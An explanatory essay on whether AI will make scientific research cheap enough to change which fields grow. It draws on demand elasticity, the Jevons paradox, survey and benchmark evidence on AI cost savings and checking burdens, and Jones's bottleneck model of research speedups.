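# Will AI make research cheap enough to change which sciences grow? Evidence from earlier computational shifts

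## What does it mean for research to become cheaper, and why might a field then grow?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now carry out steps of research that used to take trained people weeks or years, such as working out the shape of a protein, finding a proof or writing the code for an analysis. This lowers the cost of producing some kinds of knowledge.

If a new tool halves the work behind each result, a field could produce the same results with half its staff, or it could take on so many more problems that its staff doubles. Either could happen even if the tool works perfectly, so knowing how good the tool is isn't enough to predict whether the field will grow.

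Electronic computers, DNA sequencing machines, computer-aided proof and protein structure prediction have each already made some step of research far cheaper, so we can check predictions about AI against what happened in those cases. To interpret those cases, we need a few ideas from economics, starting with what counts as a cost.

### What a result costs

The cost per result is the money and working time spent to obtain one finding of a given kind and quality. Its main parts are researchers' time, equipment and materials, computing, data, and checking, which ranges from repeating an experiment to refereeing a paper.

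Time is usually the biggest cost of research. In *The Economics of AI in Academic Research*, Frechette (2025) points out that a price includes hours as well as money, and that for most researchers time is the main cost of doing a little more. Frechette runs a company that sells an AI research tool, but salaries and benefits are also the largest item in American universities' research spending. According to *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures, by type of cost*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), universities spent $117.6 billion on research and development in the 2024 fiscal year. Salaries and benefits took $51.5 billion of that, or 44%. Overheads and "other direct costs" took 22% each, equipment 3% and software 0.2%.

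These categories don't match the five parts well. NCSES's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey* puts computer usage fees and laboratory supplies on the same line as travel and tuition waivers. It has no line for data or checking, and universities leave out any research that professors do in hours budgeted for teaching. So we can't use these accounts to work out how much an AI tool would save. The 44% is still a rough guide to the share of spending that a purely labour-saving tool can affect.

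Checking should be listed separately because AI can increase it while reducing the other parts. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 46% of the scientists who reported saving time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output. If a scientist in that 46% saves ten hours on an analysis, the net saving is less than seven and a half hours.

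Making papers cheaper does not necessarily make advances cheaper. An advance is a finding that is right, new and useful to somebody, while a paper is only a claim to have made one. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models the difference as a market in which readers can ignore a paper, verify it at a cost or take it on trust. When writing gets cheaper, authors produce more papers, readers have no more attention than before, and verification becomes more expensive. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calculates that if each researcher produces *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewers have no extra hours, the checking per manuscript falls to roughly 1/*k*. If *k* is 4, a paper that would have had eight hours of scrutiny gets two. The cost per advance may well rise even though the cost per paper has fallen, because someone has to find the good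 papers among four times as many.

Even setting bad papers aside, the cost of an advance depends on what counts as an advance. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from an American think tank, cites two findings. Nick Bloom and three co-authors found that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, takes 18 times the research input it took in 1971. Teresa Fort and colleagues, who used four decades of data on firms' research spending and patents, found that firms get, if anything, more ideas per research dollar than they used to. Both findings can be right, because patents can become cheaper to produce even as it becomes more expensive to double the number of transistors on a chip. A claim that research is getting cheaper therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of result.

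### What counts as growth

A field can grow in people, output or funding, and one can grow without the others. A field might double its output with fewer researchers, or spend a larger budget on machines without hiring anyone.

People are the hardest of the three to count. NCSES asks universities for both headcount and full-time equivalents, which weight each person by the share of a working year spent on research. In its example, ten students who each do research full-time for ten weeks of the summer count as ten people but only 2.0 full-time equivalents. The survey splits money by field, but it sorts people by function (researcher, technician or support staff), sex, citizenship and education instead, so it will show a change in a field's funding but not in its staffing. Universities also skip the staffing questions more often, with a nonresponse rate of 22.9% for full-time equivalents,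 compared with less than 5% for most questions (NCSES 2025).

### Elasticity, with an example

When results become cheaper, the amount of work can rise or fall, depending on how many more results people want at the lower price. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity wanted rises when the price falls by one per cent.

Suppose the price of a result in some field is the cost of the human hours behind it, and a tool halves both the hours and the price. If the elasticity of demand is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the number of results the field's users want by 2 to the power of that elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, they want four times as many results, so total spending and hours worked both double. With an elasticity of 0.5, they want only about 41% more results, so spending and hours both fall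 by about 29%.

| Elasticity of demand | Results | Spending | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | down 50% | down 50% |
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% | down 29% |
| 1 | doubled | no change | no change |
| 2 | quadrupled | doubled | doubled |

In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) shows that when competition passes every gain in productivity on to buyers as a lower price, an industry's employment rises if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The labour an industry employs equals the quantity people buy divided by output per worker. A 1% gain in productivity raises the quantity bought by a percentage equal to the elasticity and cuts the labour per unit by 1%. Employment therefore changes by the elasticity minus one, in per cent.

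Bessen used this rule to explain why employment in American cotton textiles, steel and cars rose for decades while machines made each worker far more productive, then fell as productivity kept rising. Over the 19th century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed more workers. Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, and for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982.

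This happens because people value some uses of cloth much more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but only a low one for curtains. While cloth is expensive, each price cut makes new uses affordable. Once everybody has both clothes and curtains, a further cut adds almost no demand. Demand for a product is therefore elastic only for a time, and there is no reason to think a science is different. A field could hire for thirty years because of one cheap tool, then shrink because of the next.

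Economists use the term Jevons paradox for cases where demand is so elastic that greater efficiency raises total use. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued against the belief that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal last longer. He wrote that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they burned per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and that their total coal consumption had then risen tenfold.

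Jevons thought the same held for labour, and gave the example of seamstresses, who often earned more once they had sewing machines. But the paradox is not a law, as *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) notes when applying it to AI systems that evaluate work. Use will not rise much if there was little unmet demand, or if other costs, such as reviewing the machine's output, outweigh the saving.

Those other costs matter a great deal in science. The worked example assumed that labour was the whole price. Suppose instead that labour is 44% of it, the share of salaries in the university accounts, and that a tool halves only that part. The price of a result then falls by 22%. With an elasticity of 2, the field produces 64% more results and spends 28% more money, and yet its researchers put in 18% fewer hours. By two of the three measures the field has grown, and by the third it has shrunk. Hours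 would stop falling only at an elasticity of about 2.8. (That bar is probably somewhat too high, since overheads and payments to partner institutions pay for people too.)

### Substitutes and complements

It also matters whose hours the tool saves. A tool can be a substitute for one kind of work, replacing it so that employers want less of it, and a complement to another, making it easier or more valuable so that they want more of it.

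Most research tools are substitutes for some kinds of research work and complements to others. Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*, an economist's essay on the profession, describes AI as a change in relative prices, with literature searches, coding and drafting becoming much cheaper. Once many people can produce competent routine work, the essay argues, judgement about what is worth studying and which results to believe is the scarce input. On that account, AI is a substitute for the assistant who cleans the data and a complement to the person who picks the question. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in a chapter for a 2025 workshop on the economics of science, also stress how much depends on scientists' expertise in using AI. The same program can be a substitute in one laboratory and a complement in another. A structure predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's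 system for predicting protein shapes, might spare one laboratory a measurement and give another a head start on a harder one.

Growing demand can preserve jobs only if the work still needs people. Bessen's rule covers technology that makes workers more productive, and he sets aside complete replacement by machines, which he considered rare. If a machine does every step, the work takes no human hours, however many results people want. How close AI comes to that in a given field matters at least as much as the elasticity of demand.

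### One budget, many fields

People who wanted more cotton cloth could spend more on it, but science has fewer buyers, and the largest ones work to a budget. The US federal government paid for $64.7 billion of university research in the 2024 fiscal year, 55% of the total, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds, R&D field*. Sekar and Angert (2026), of the Congressional Research Service, find that funding for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has been roughly flat since 2024. They estimate that, after inflation, its 2026 funding is 10.3% below the 2003 peak.

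When a research budget is fixed, growth in one field can reduce funding for another. A funder might split $100 million evenly between two fields before a new tool halves the price of results in one of them. If the funder's elasticity of demand for those results is 1.5, spending on the cheaper field rises from $50 million to about $71 million. The other field's funding falls to about $29 million, a cut of 41%, even though the quality of its work hasn't changed. If the elasticity is 0.5, spending on the cheaper field falls to about $35 million and the other field gets about $65 million.

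If AI made every field cheaper while total funding stayed fixed, the overall elasticity would be exactly 1, because the funder would spend everything it saved on more research. Science would produce many more results with roughly the same number of researchers, unless money moved from salaries to machines.

Scientists also move between topics less easily than money does. *The Elasticity of Science* used NIH data to measure how far scientists will change direction in return for funding (a different elasticity from the one above). Getting a scientist to work on even a marginally different topic took a substantial amount of money. A field with a windfall may therefore spend it on equipment and newly trained people before it attracts many experts from nearby fields.

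### When would demand be elastic?

Theorems and protein structures have no market price from which to estimate an elasticity. There are still signs to look for.

The most important source of elastic demand for research is probably a stock of unsolved problems that people already care about but that cost slightly too much to attempt. Jevons gave an engineering example, the steam plough, which "hangs upon the verge of commercial possibility". It cost about as much to run as a plough with horses, so a modest saving in fuel would have put it on farms everywhere. Demand is less elastic in a field whose main questions already have answers, as it was for cotton in 1995.

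It also helps a field grow if people in other fields can use its results. If only a dozen specialists can use a result, they will soon run out of uses for it, whatever it costs. Results that chemists, doctors and engineers can use have many more potential users, and each of those groups may have its own backlog of work that needs them.

Economists count the desire for a result as demand only when a government, company or foundation pays for it. The comparison with cotton is weakest here. A shopper sees the lower price and can buy more the same day, whereas a funder may take years to notice that a kind of result has become cheap, or may notice at once and spend the saving on something else.

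Each historical case can therefore be tested on four outcomes:

1. **Pace.** Did the field make advances faster, as opposed to publishing more papers?
2. **Number of researchers.** Did more people work in the field, and were they the same kinds of people? Growth here would point to elastic demand and to a tool that left plenty for humans to do.
3. **Direction.** Did scientists choose different questions and objects to study? This can change even when output and staff do not.
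4. **Funding.** Did the field's budget rise after its costs fell, and did that money come from new sources or from other fields?

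## Where does AI make research cheaper today?

AI can save computing or people's time. A neural network that replaces a weather simulation needs far less computer time, while a language model that reads papers or writes code does work that people would otherwise be paid to do. The most systematic evidence is about computing, although salaries take a much larger share of most research budgets than computing does.

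### Replacing a calculation

*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collects 2,507 comparisons, each between two methods of analysis applied to the same task and data. The comparisons come from 268 papers in 27 disciplines, dated from 2000 to early 2025.

The study sorts methods into three families. Traditional statistics finds patterns in data without neural networks. Scientific computing starts from physical or mathematical laws, as in simulations of fluids and molecules. AI includes any method built on a neural network. AI replaces traditional statistics in 825 of the comparisons and scientific computing in 297, a total of only 1,122. Most of the rest compare two methods from the same family.

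The papers used more than 284 measures of performance and 239 measures of cost, so Manso and colleagues needed a common scale. For every comparison, they recorded whether the new method performed better or worse and whether it cost more or less. Where a paper gave numbers, they also divided the new method's figure by the old one's and took the base-10 logarithm. A cost score of 1 means ten times the cost, and a score of −2 means a hundredth. Ratios have no units, so seconds and processor-hours can go into the same average. Logarithms also keep one extreme case from dominating the average. For example, savings of 10-fold and 100,000-fold average to 1,000-fold on this scale, whereas their ordinary average is about 50,000-fold.

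One example comes from gravitational-wave astronomy. Astronomers usually estimate the properties of a signal's source by matching the signal against a large set of calculated waveforms. George and Huerta trained a neural network to estimate the same properties. It ran about 10,000 times faster, but its average error was 22%, compared with 18% for waveform matching. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, its cost score is therefore −4 and its performance score is the logarithm of 18/22, or about −0.09. An observatory that wants to alert other telescopes before an event fades might accept the extra error, but someone compiling a careful catalogue would probably keep the slower method.

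The results depend heavily on what AI replaces:

| Outcome for AI | Replacing traditional statistics | Replacing scientific computing |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better but more expensive | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Worse and more expensive | 23.6% | 7.4% |

AI performed about 23% better than traditional statistics on average but cost about ten times as much. Compared with scientific computing, it was about 614 times cheaper on average, though only 137 comparisons had usable cost numbers and the median saving was closer to 330 times. AI has also become a better replacement for simulations. It was both better and cheaper in 22.2% of simulation comparisons before 2012 and in 49.5% from 2020 to 2024.

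AI had a higher computing cost than the older method in 65% of the 1,122 replacements. Research didn't necessarily get more expensive, because cost per result means the cost of a result of a given quality, and in most of those cases AI also made better predictions. But the increase fits poorly with the idea that AI makes analysis cheap everywhere.

Earth and space scientists have gained most. AI was both better and cheaper in 38.3% of their comparisons, against 8.0% in the life sciences. Much of that gap reflects the older methods that AI was compared with. Life scientists mostly compare AI with statistics, which already costs little to run, while nearly half the Earth and space comparisons involve simulations. But the mix of older methods can't be the whole explanation. Physics, chemistry and the other physical modelling sciences have almost the same mix as Earth and space science, yet AI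 was better and cheaper in only 21.7% of their cases. Engineers did worst, with AI both worse and more expensive in 39.0% of 59 comparisons.

Scientists may do better by keeping the old method and adding AI to one part of it. The combination was both better and cheaper in 69.6% of the 79 cases of this kind. The sample is small, and people presumably add AI to steps they already know are slow.

The study measures only computing resources, so it leaves out the weeks someone spends building and testing a neural network. Only 45% of the comparisons quantify those resources, and the figures mix running time, training time and hardware use. Manso and colleagues found no sign that papers reported resource use more often when AI performed better, but that test can't detect comparisons that nobody published. The data end in early 2025, before the current AI agents, which are language models that use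 tools and work through long tasks with little supervision.

How much a 614-fold saving in computing lowers the cost of a result also depends on computing's share of the project's budget. If that share is 5%, the cost falls by just under 5%, and if it is half, the cost nearly halves. Climate modellers are closer to the second case, and for them the saving can change what is worth attempting. Stanford HAI's *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* describes Samudra, a model that predicts the state of the ocean about 1,000 times faster than traditional models and can simulate 1,000 years of climate in a day on a single graphics processor.

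### Saving researchers' time

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them just under 7 hours a week on average. They said they put most of that time back into research.

Seven hours is 17.5% of a 40-hour week. If everyone on a university's research payroll saved that much time, and salaries were 44% of costs, as in the American accounts, the cost per result would fall by about 8%. If they spent a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output, the fall would be about 6%. Either saving would be useful, but far smaller than the 614-fold figure.

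Even the 6% figure could be too high or too low. Many of the survey's authors work for Google, which sells AI tools. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have over-represented frequent AI users. The scientists also had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers surveys useful but flawed, chiefly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. On the other hand, an average over all scientists hides those who have handed whole projects to agents.

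In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), 13 climate scientists used an AI system to help write a scientific assessment, and their estimates of how much it sped them up varied widely. They estimated that a comparable task without AI would take between 100 and more than 200 person-hours. Just over half thought AI had made them two to three times faster, and 31% thought it had made them more than ten times faster, though none fully trusted the system.

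Controlled trials would be better evidence, but the ones people usually cite measure tasks other than research. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research that people direct and agents carry out, cites an experiment in which programmers finished a task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant, and a 14% productivity gain in customer support. It acknowledges that neither measures agent-led research. Trials are also getting harder to run. In *Does AI speed up research?*, futureecon and Iyer describe a 2025 study in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. In a follow-up with newer models, more participants dropped out because they didn't want to give up AI for part of their work. Their absence probably biases the measured gain downwards.

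Scientists also use AI unevenly across the steps of research. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Savings on these tasks help nearly everyone a little, but they don't lower the cost of running an experiment.

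### One task with and without AI

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a project that used agents to build software that turns source material into multiple-choice questions and then evaluates them. The work took about ten days at roughly eight hours a day and cost $62 in usage charges, plus subscriptions of $40 a month. The paper estimates that a doctoral student would have needed about six months of full-time work to do it by hand.

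The table below prices both versions at an assumed $50 per working hour, counting six months as 26 weeks of 40 hours.

| | By hand (estimated) | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 1,040 | 80 |
| Labour | $52,000 | $4,000 |
| AI charges and one month's subscriptions | none | $102 |
| Total | $52,000 | $4,102 |

On these figures, AI cuts the cost by 92%, and almost all of the remaining cost is still labour. The six-month estimate is the weak point, because nobody did the project by hand to check it. The person directing the agents also needed expertise that a doctoral student may not have. If the project would have taken two months by hand, and the expert costs $150 an hour, the saving falls to about 30%.

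The paper presents the result as a saving in elapsed time for a skilled user and warns against reading it as a fall in the cost of research. That seems too cautious for this project, because the expert would have to cost about 13 times as much per hour as the student to cancel the saving. The warning is fair for research in general, because this was a software project with no laboratory work, which is about as favourable a case as one could pick.

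AI also makes reviewing the literature faster. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) estimates that a researcher needs two to three weeks to read and synthesise 100 to 200 papers, and describes an agent that produces a thematic synthesis in under ten minutes. But the agent's user hasn't read the papers. If the review was meant to help somebody understand the field well enough to choose a question, that person still has much of the reading to do.

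### What agents cost to run

An AI-written paper can cost very little. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one early system, The AI Scientist, produced complete papers for about $15 each. Another, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, using 11.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write, and that companies charge for). These figures don't measure the cost of a scientific advance. The paper also found that fully automated systems had not consistently met the standards of major conferences and journals by June 2026.

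In a more recent experiment that was closer to ordinary research, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) gave groups of commercially available agents a field or topic, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts, as well as 8 proposals for laboratory research. The two researchers paid $800 a month for four subscriptions. At per-token prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000.

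That comes to $15 for each of the 53 papers and proposals at the subscription price, or about $280 at the metered price. A laboratory that ran agents at that pace all year would pay about $10,000 with subscriptions or $195,000 at metered rates. The metered cost is well above a US postdoctoral researcher's salary, and some institutions have to pay it because of privacy rules or usage caps. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay, anticipates that junior scientists will worry about institutions spending money on tokens instead of staff.

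Harder problems can cost far more. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth external force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that the run would have cost a customer several million to about ten million dollars.

AI bills can rise even as tokens get cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. One reason is that agents use many tokens. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) summarises research that found coding agents use about 1,000 times as many as a conversation about code. If each token costs a tenth of what it did, a task that needs 1,000 times as many tokens still costs 100 times as much.

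Fortune quotes an economist who calls this the Jevons paradox. The extra spending does look like elastic demand, but some of it pays for a better product and would have happened without the price cut, because the agents of 2026 can do things that the chatbots of 2023 could not.

### The cost of checking

Most of the cost of getting trustworthy results from the agents is in checking their work. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that the checking would take about 160 working days, at three days for each paper or proposal, and they think three days is probably too short. At $50 an hour, that is about $64,000 of labour, more than four times the metered price of producing the work and 80 times the price of a month's subscriptions. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

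The same shift appears in less ambitious uses. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 89% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Researchers interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) described fabricated publications, incorrect citations and inaccurate summaries. One found that AI made writing a database search much faster, but reading the results still took the most time.

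In mathematics, a program such as Lean can do some of the checking by verifying every step of a formal proof. The agents that produced the Navier–Stokes proof ran for 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, but that is much less work than reading 166 pages line by line.

Elsewhere, automatic checks are cheap but less conclusive. futureecon and Iyer describe a tool that reviews a paper's mathematics, citations and figures in 20 to 40 minutes for $50. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment, the agents first reported certified bounds on the best possible answer for 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents later found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, and the final count was 203. It is encouraging that agents caught the mistake without human help, but the mistake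 was in the program that was supposed to guarantee the results.

Human review is imperfect too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. If AI review became as reliable as human review, a field could spend less on checking without lowering its standards, though AI reviewers trained on similar data tend to miss the same problems.

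### Which research has the most to gain?

The ranking below orders types of research by the share of their cost that AI can now reduce. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, because the studies measure different things and can't be combined into a single percentage.

| Rank | Type of research | Costs within AI's reach | Main costs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics and theory | Finding arguments, writing, and checking formal proofs | Understanding results and choosing problems |
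| 2 | Simulation, as in climate science | Computing, coding and analysis | Observations to test predictions against |
| 3 | Analysis of existing data and literature | Searching, coding, analysis and drafting | Careful reading and checking |
| 4 | Laboratory research | Choosing experiments, analysis and writing | Materials, instruments and bench work |
| 5 | Animal, clinical and field research | Planning, analysis and writing | Animals, patients, travel and waiting |

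Mathematics ranks first because researchers' time is nearly its whole cost and a computer can do much of the checking. Simulation and data analysis come next, but their order is less certain. Simulation ranks higher because AI can cut both its computing and labour costs, whereas replacing a statistical method with AI usually raises computing costs. But in most data analysis, people's time costs much more than computing. If researchers could rely on agents' checks, data analysis could move up to second.

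Laboratory work ranks low because AI has hardly changed it. In *Why 69% of life sciences firms can't measure AI's impact* (Buntz, 2026), only 1% of life-science professionals reported finding value in AI projects in the wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals. Robots can run some experiments, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these are mostly in chemistry and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

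AI can lower the cost of a laboratory result, even when each experiment costs the same, by helping scientists choose better experiments. Google DeepMind describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two candidates, and Co-Scientist, an AI agent, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to estimate a saving, and the company that built the agent chose the example. If the pattern held up, the cost of finding each successful treatment could fall a long way.

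## How much can AI speed up a field when other steps stay slow?

Speeding up one step of a research project saves at most the time that step took. Engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to predict how much faster a computer runs when one of its parts improves, and the same rule applies to research. If a step takes a share *s* of the total time and becomes λ times faster, the whole project becomes 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/λ) times faster. The biologist Ran Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), applies the law to reading the literature and forming hypotheses. If these take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Even if a step takes a third of the time, speeding it up can make the whole project at most 1.5 times faster.

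A laboratory can do somewhat better than this by spending the money it saves on the steps that are still slow. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) includes this option in a model that estimates how much AI could speed up a field.

### Jones's model

Jones divides research into many tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and testing a prototype. The automation share, γ, is the fraction of these tasks that machines perform. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. In the model, people can do every task, so a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. Machine productivity, *M*, is an average of how productive machines are at the tasks they perform. The parameter θ (theta) sets how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest.

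Jones calculates the pace of progress by raising the output on each task to the power θ, averaging the results, and raising that average to the power 1/θ. When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. When θ is below zero, the weakest tasks affect the result most.

With θ = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and AI raises one of them to 10, the ordinary average rises to 5.5 but the harmonic mean rises only to 1.8. Even if AI makes that output infinite, the harmonic mean is only 2. Amdahl's law is also a harmonic mean, because the times of the steps add up and each step's time is the reciprocal of its speed. In the San Francisco Fed talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones compares research to a rocket,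 which won't fly without its engine however good the other parts are.

Jones then works out how a laboratory with a fixed budget should divide its money between people and machines to make the fastest progress. If machine productivity rises λ-fold, the pace of progress initially rises by a factor of

η = (1 − (1 − λ^(−b))s)^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1),

where *s* is now the share of spending that goes on machines. For θ = −1, *b* is 1/2, and the formula simplifies to η = 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/√λ)².

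Jones sets *s* at 1/3, because American and OECD statistics put labour at about two-thirds of research spending. The gains then level off quickly:

| Increase in machine productivity | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.23 times |
| 10 times | 1.68 times |
| 100 times | 2.04 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.18 times |
| Unlimited | 2.25 times |

Amdahl's law alone would limit the speedup to 1.5 times. But once the automated tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can use the third of its budget they used to take to pay for more human work, so people put 1.5 times as many hours into the remaining tasks. This raises the ceiling to 2.25 times (1.5 × 1.5).

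In this case, the laboratory responds to better machines by employing more people on the same budget. The result also depends on whether spending more can speed up the work. If the slow step is waiting for mice to age, a larger budget pays for more mice but doesn't make them age faster, so a single project would be only 1.5 times as fast.

If a field produces results 2.25 times as fast on the same budget, each result costs 56% less. Whether funders then raise or cut the field's budget depends on how many more results they want at the lower cost, which the model doesn't cover.

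Even 2.25 is an overestimate, because much non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, unlimited productivity on that half would raise the pace to 1.44 times its current level. If computing is 5% of a field's spending, even the 614-fold average saving that Manso and colleagues found when AI replaced simulations would raise the pace by only about 10%.

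### When AI takes over people's tasks

AI can speed up a field much more by taking over tasks from people. If people still do a fraction ρ (rho) of the tasks they do today, the ceiling on the pace is 1/(ρ(1 − *s*))², assuming unlimited machine productivity and θ = −1.

If AI takes a quarter of the human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the ceiling is 4 times the old pace. If it takes 90%, the ceiling is 225 times the old pace, because automation helps in two ways. The tasks that people keep account for only a fifteenth of the original delay. The whole budget now goes to those tasks, so each one also gets 15 times as many hours as before. The two effects multiply, and 15 times 15 is 225.

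The ceilings depend heavily on θ. The table applies Jones's formula to three values of θ, with machines again accounting for a third of initial spending.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| A quarter | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Half | 5.2 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 58 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

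Automation hardly speeds up progress if machines are only slightly cheaper than people. In one of Jones's examples, machines do half of all tasks on a third of the budget, which implies that they cost a quarter as much as people for the same output. If equally cheap machines took over the remaining tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times faster.

The formula gives a much higher ceiling for fields made up almost entirely of thinking. In pure mathematics or software design, AI could in principle take over nearly every task, and the last few matter most. Increasing AI's share of the tasks from 90% to 95% raises the ceiling from 225 to 900. Suppose that in drug development 60% of the human tasks happen at the bench or in the clinic, and AI can take over only the other 40%. The ceiling is then about 6, even with equally capable AI.

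The figures 225 and 900 are not forecasts, because they depend on AI being infinitely good at its tasks. They also depend on a laboratory being able to put 15 or 30 times as many hours into a remaining task and get 15 or 30 times as much out of it. A mathematician with 30 times as long to think about which problem matters probably won't choose 30 times as well. The ranking of fields is more believable than the sizes of the gains.

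### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones's value of θ comes from a study by Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), who compared team members' citation records with the success of their joint papers and patents. A team's results depended more on its less-cited members than on its most-cited ones, and were typically close to the harmonic mean of the members' records. According to Jones, θ was below zero in every one of hundreds of fields, with a median of about −1.

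This is good evidence that research has bottlenecks, but a slow task is often easier to work around than a weak colleague. A team can't easily replace an author halfway through a project, whereas a laboratory can redesign a slow step, outsource it or sometimes skip it. People in the study also tended to work with others who had similar records, so teams that mixed strong and weak members were unusual and may have done badly for other reasons. Both points suggest that θ for tasks could be closer to zero than −1, which would raise the ceilings. But in some research a single weak part does even more damage than the harmonic mean implies, as when a drug works well but fails its safety tests and so can't be used.

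Jones also argues from history that if a central task in a field became vastly easier and progress didn't speed up much, other tasks must have been holding it back. One of his examples is regression by computer, which did little to speed up economics as far as he can tell. In the economy as a whole, he says, computers now do about 10¹⁷ times as many calculations per dollar as they did five decades ago, while overall productivity has roughly tripled. This evidence makes a θ of 1 very hard to believe, but we can't tell from it whether θ is −0.5 or −2.

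A better test, as Jones proposes, would vary how well a team performs particular research tasks and measure the effect on the final result. PaperBench, which tests whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, offers a starting point because its designers split the work into 8,316 tasks they could grade separately. In 2025 the best AI system could do 21% of them. A test like this can measure the automation share directly, although replicating a paper leaves out deciding what to study.

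The model assumes a fixed list of tasks, which could bias the answer in either direction. New tools create new work, such as checking AI output, some of which people must do. But a new method can also make an old task unnecessary. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to the fixed list in a related model of the whole economy, and predicts that AI will be general enough to automate the slow tasks earlier than past trends imply.

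Jones also holds wages and machine prices fixed because research is only about 3% of the economy. This is reasonable for computers, which are used throughout the economy, but less convincing for people with rare skills. If every cancer laboratory tried to hire 50% more mouse specialists, the specialists' pay would rise, and part of the money freed by AI would go to higher salaries rather than to hiring more specialists.

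All these figures describe the first burst of progress. Discoveries may become harder to make as a field uses up the easier ones, and Jones includes a parameter, φ (phi), for how past progress affects later progress. If φ is −1, a permanent tenfold rise in research effectiveness leaves the field, in the long run, only about 3.2 times as far along as it would otherwise be. A field could advance quickly for a few years and then slow down, even if its AI stayed just as good.

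### From one field to the whole economy

Bottlenecks appear again when advances in different fields combine. Cheaper solar cells don't lower the cost of a restaurant meal, which still needs a cook and a waiter. As some goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on things that are hard to improve, and slow progress in those things limits how fast the whole economy grows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Similarly, a person whose cancer is curable can still die of heart disease or dementia. Jones concludes that AI would have to speed up most kinds of research to increase economic growth tenfold.

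Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti with the same kind of weak links. In that model, automation eventually speeds up growth, but output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40. They also cite Jones's calculation that automating all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50% even if the machines were infinitely productive. This is the same 1.5-fold limit that Amdahl's law sets for a project, applied to a whole economy.

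Even a small acceleration makes a large difference over time. Productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since the Industrial Revolution, and at that rate living standards would rise about 15-fold over the next 150 years. At 2.6%, which is 1.44 times as fast, they would rise about 50-fold.

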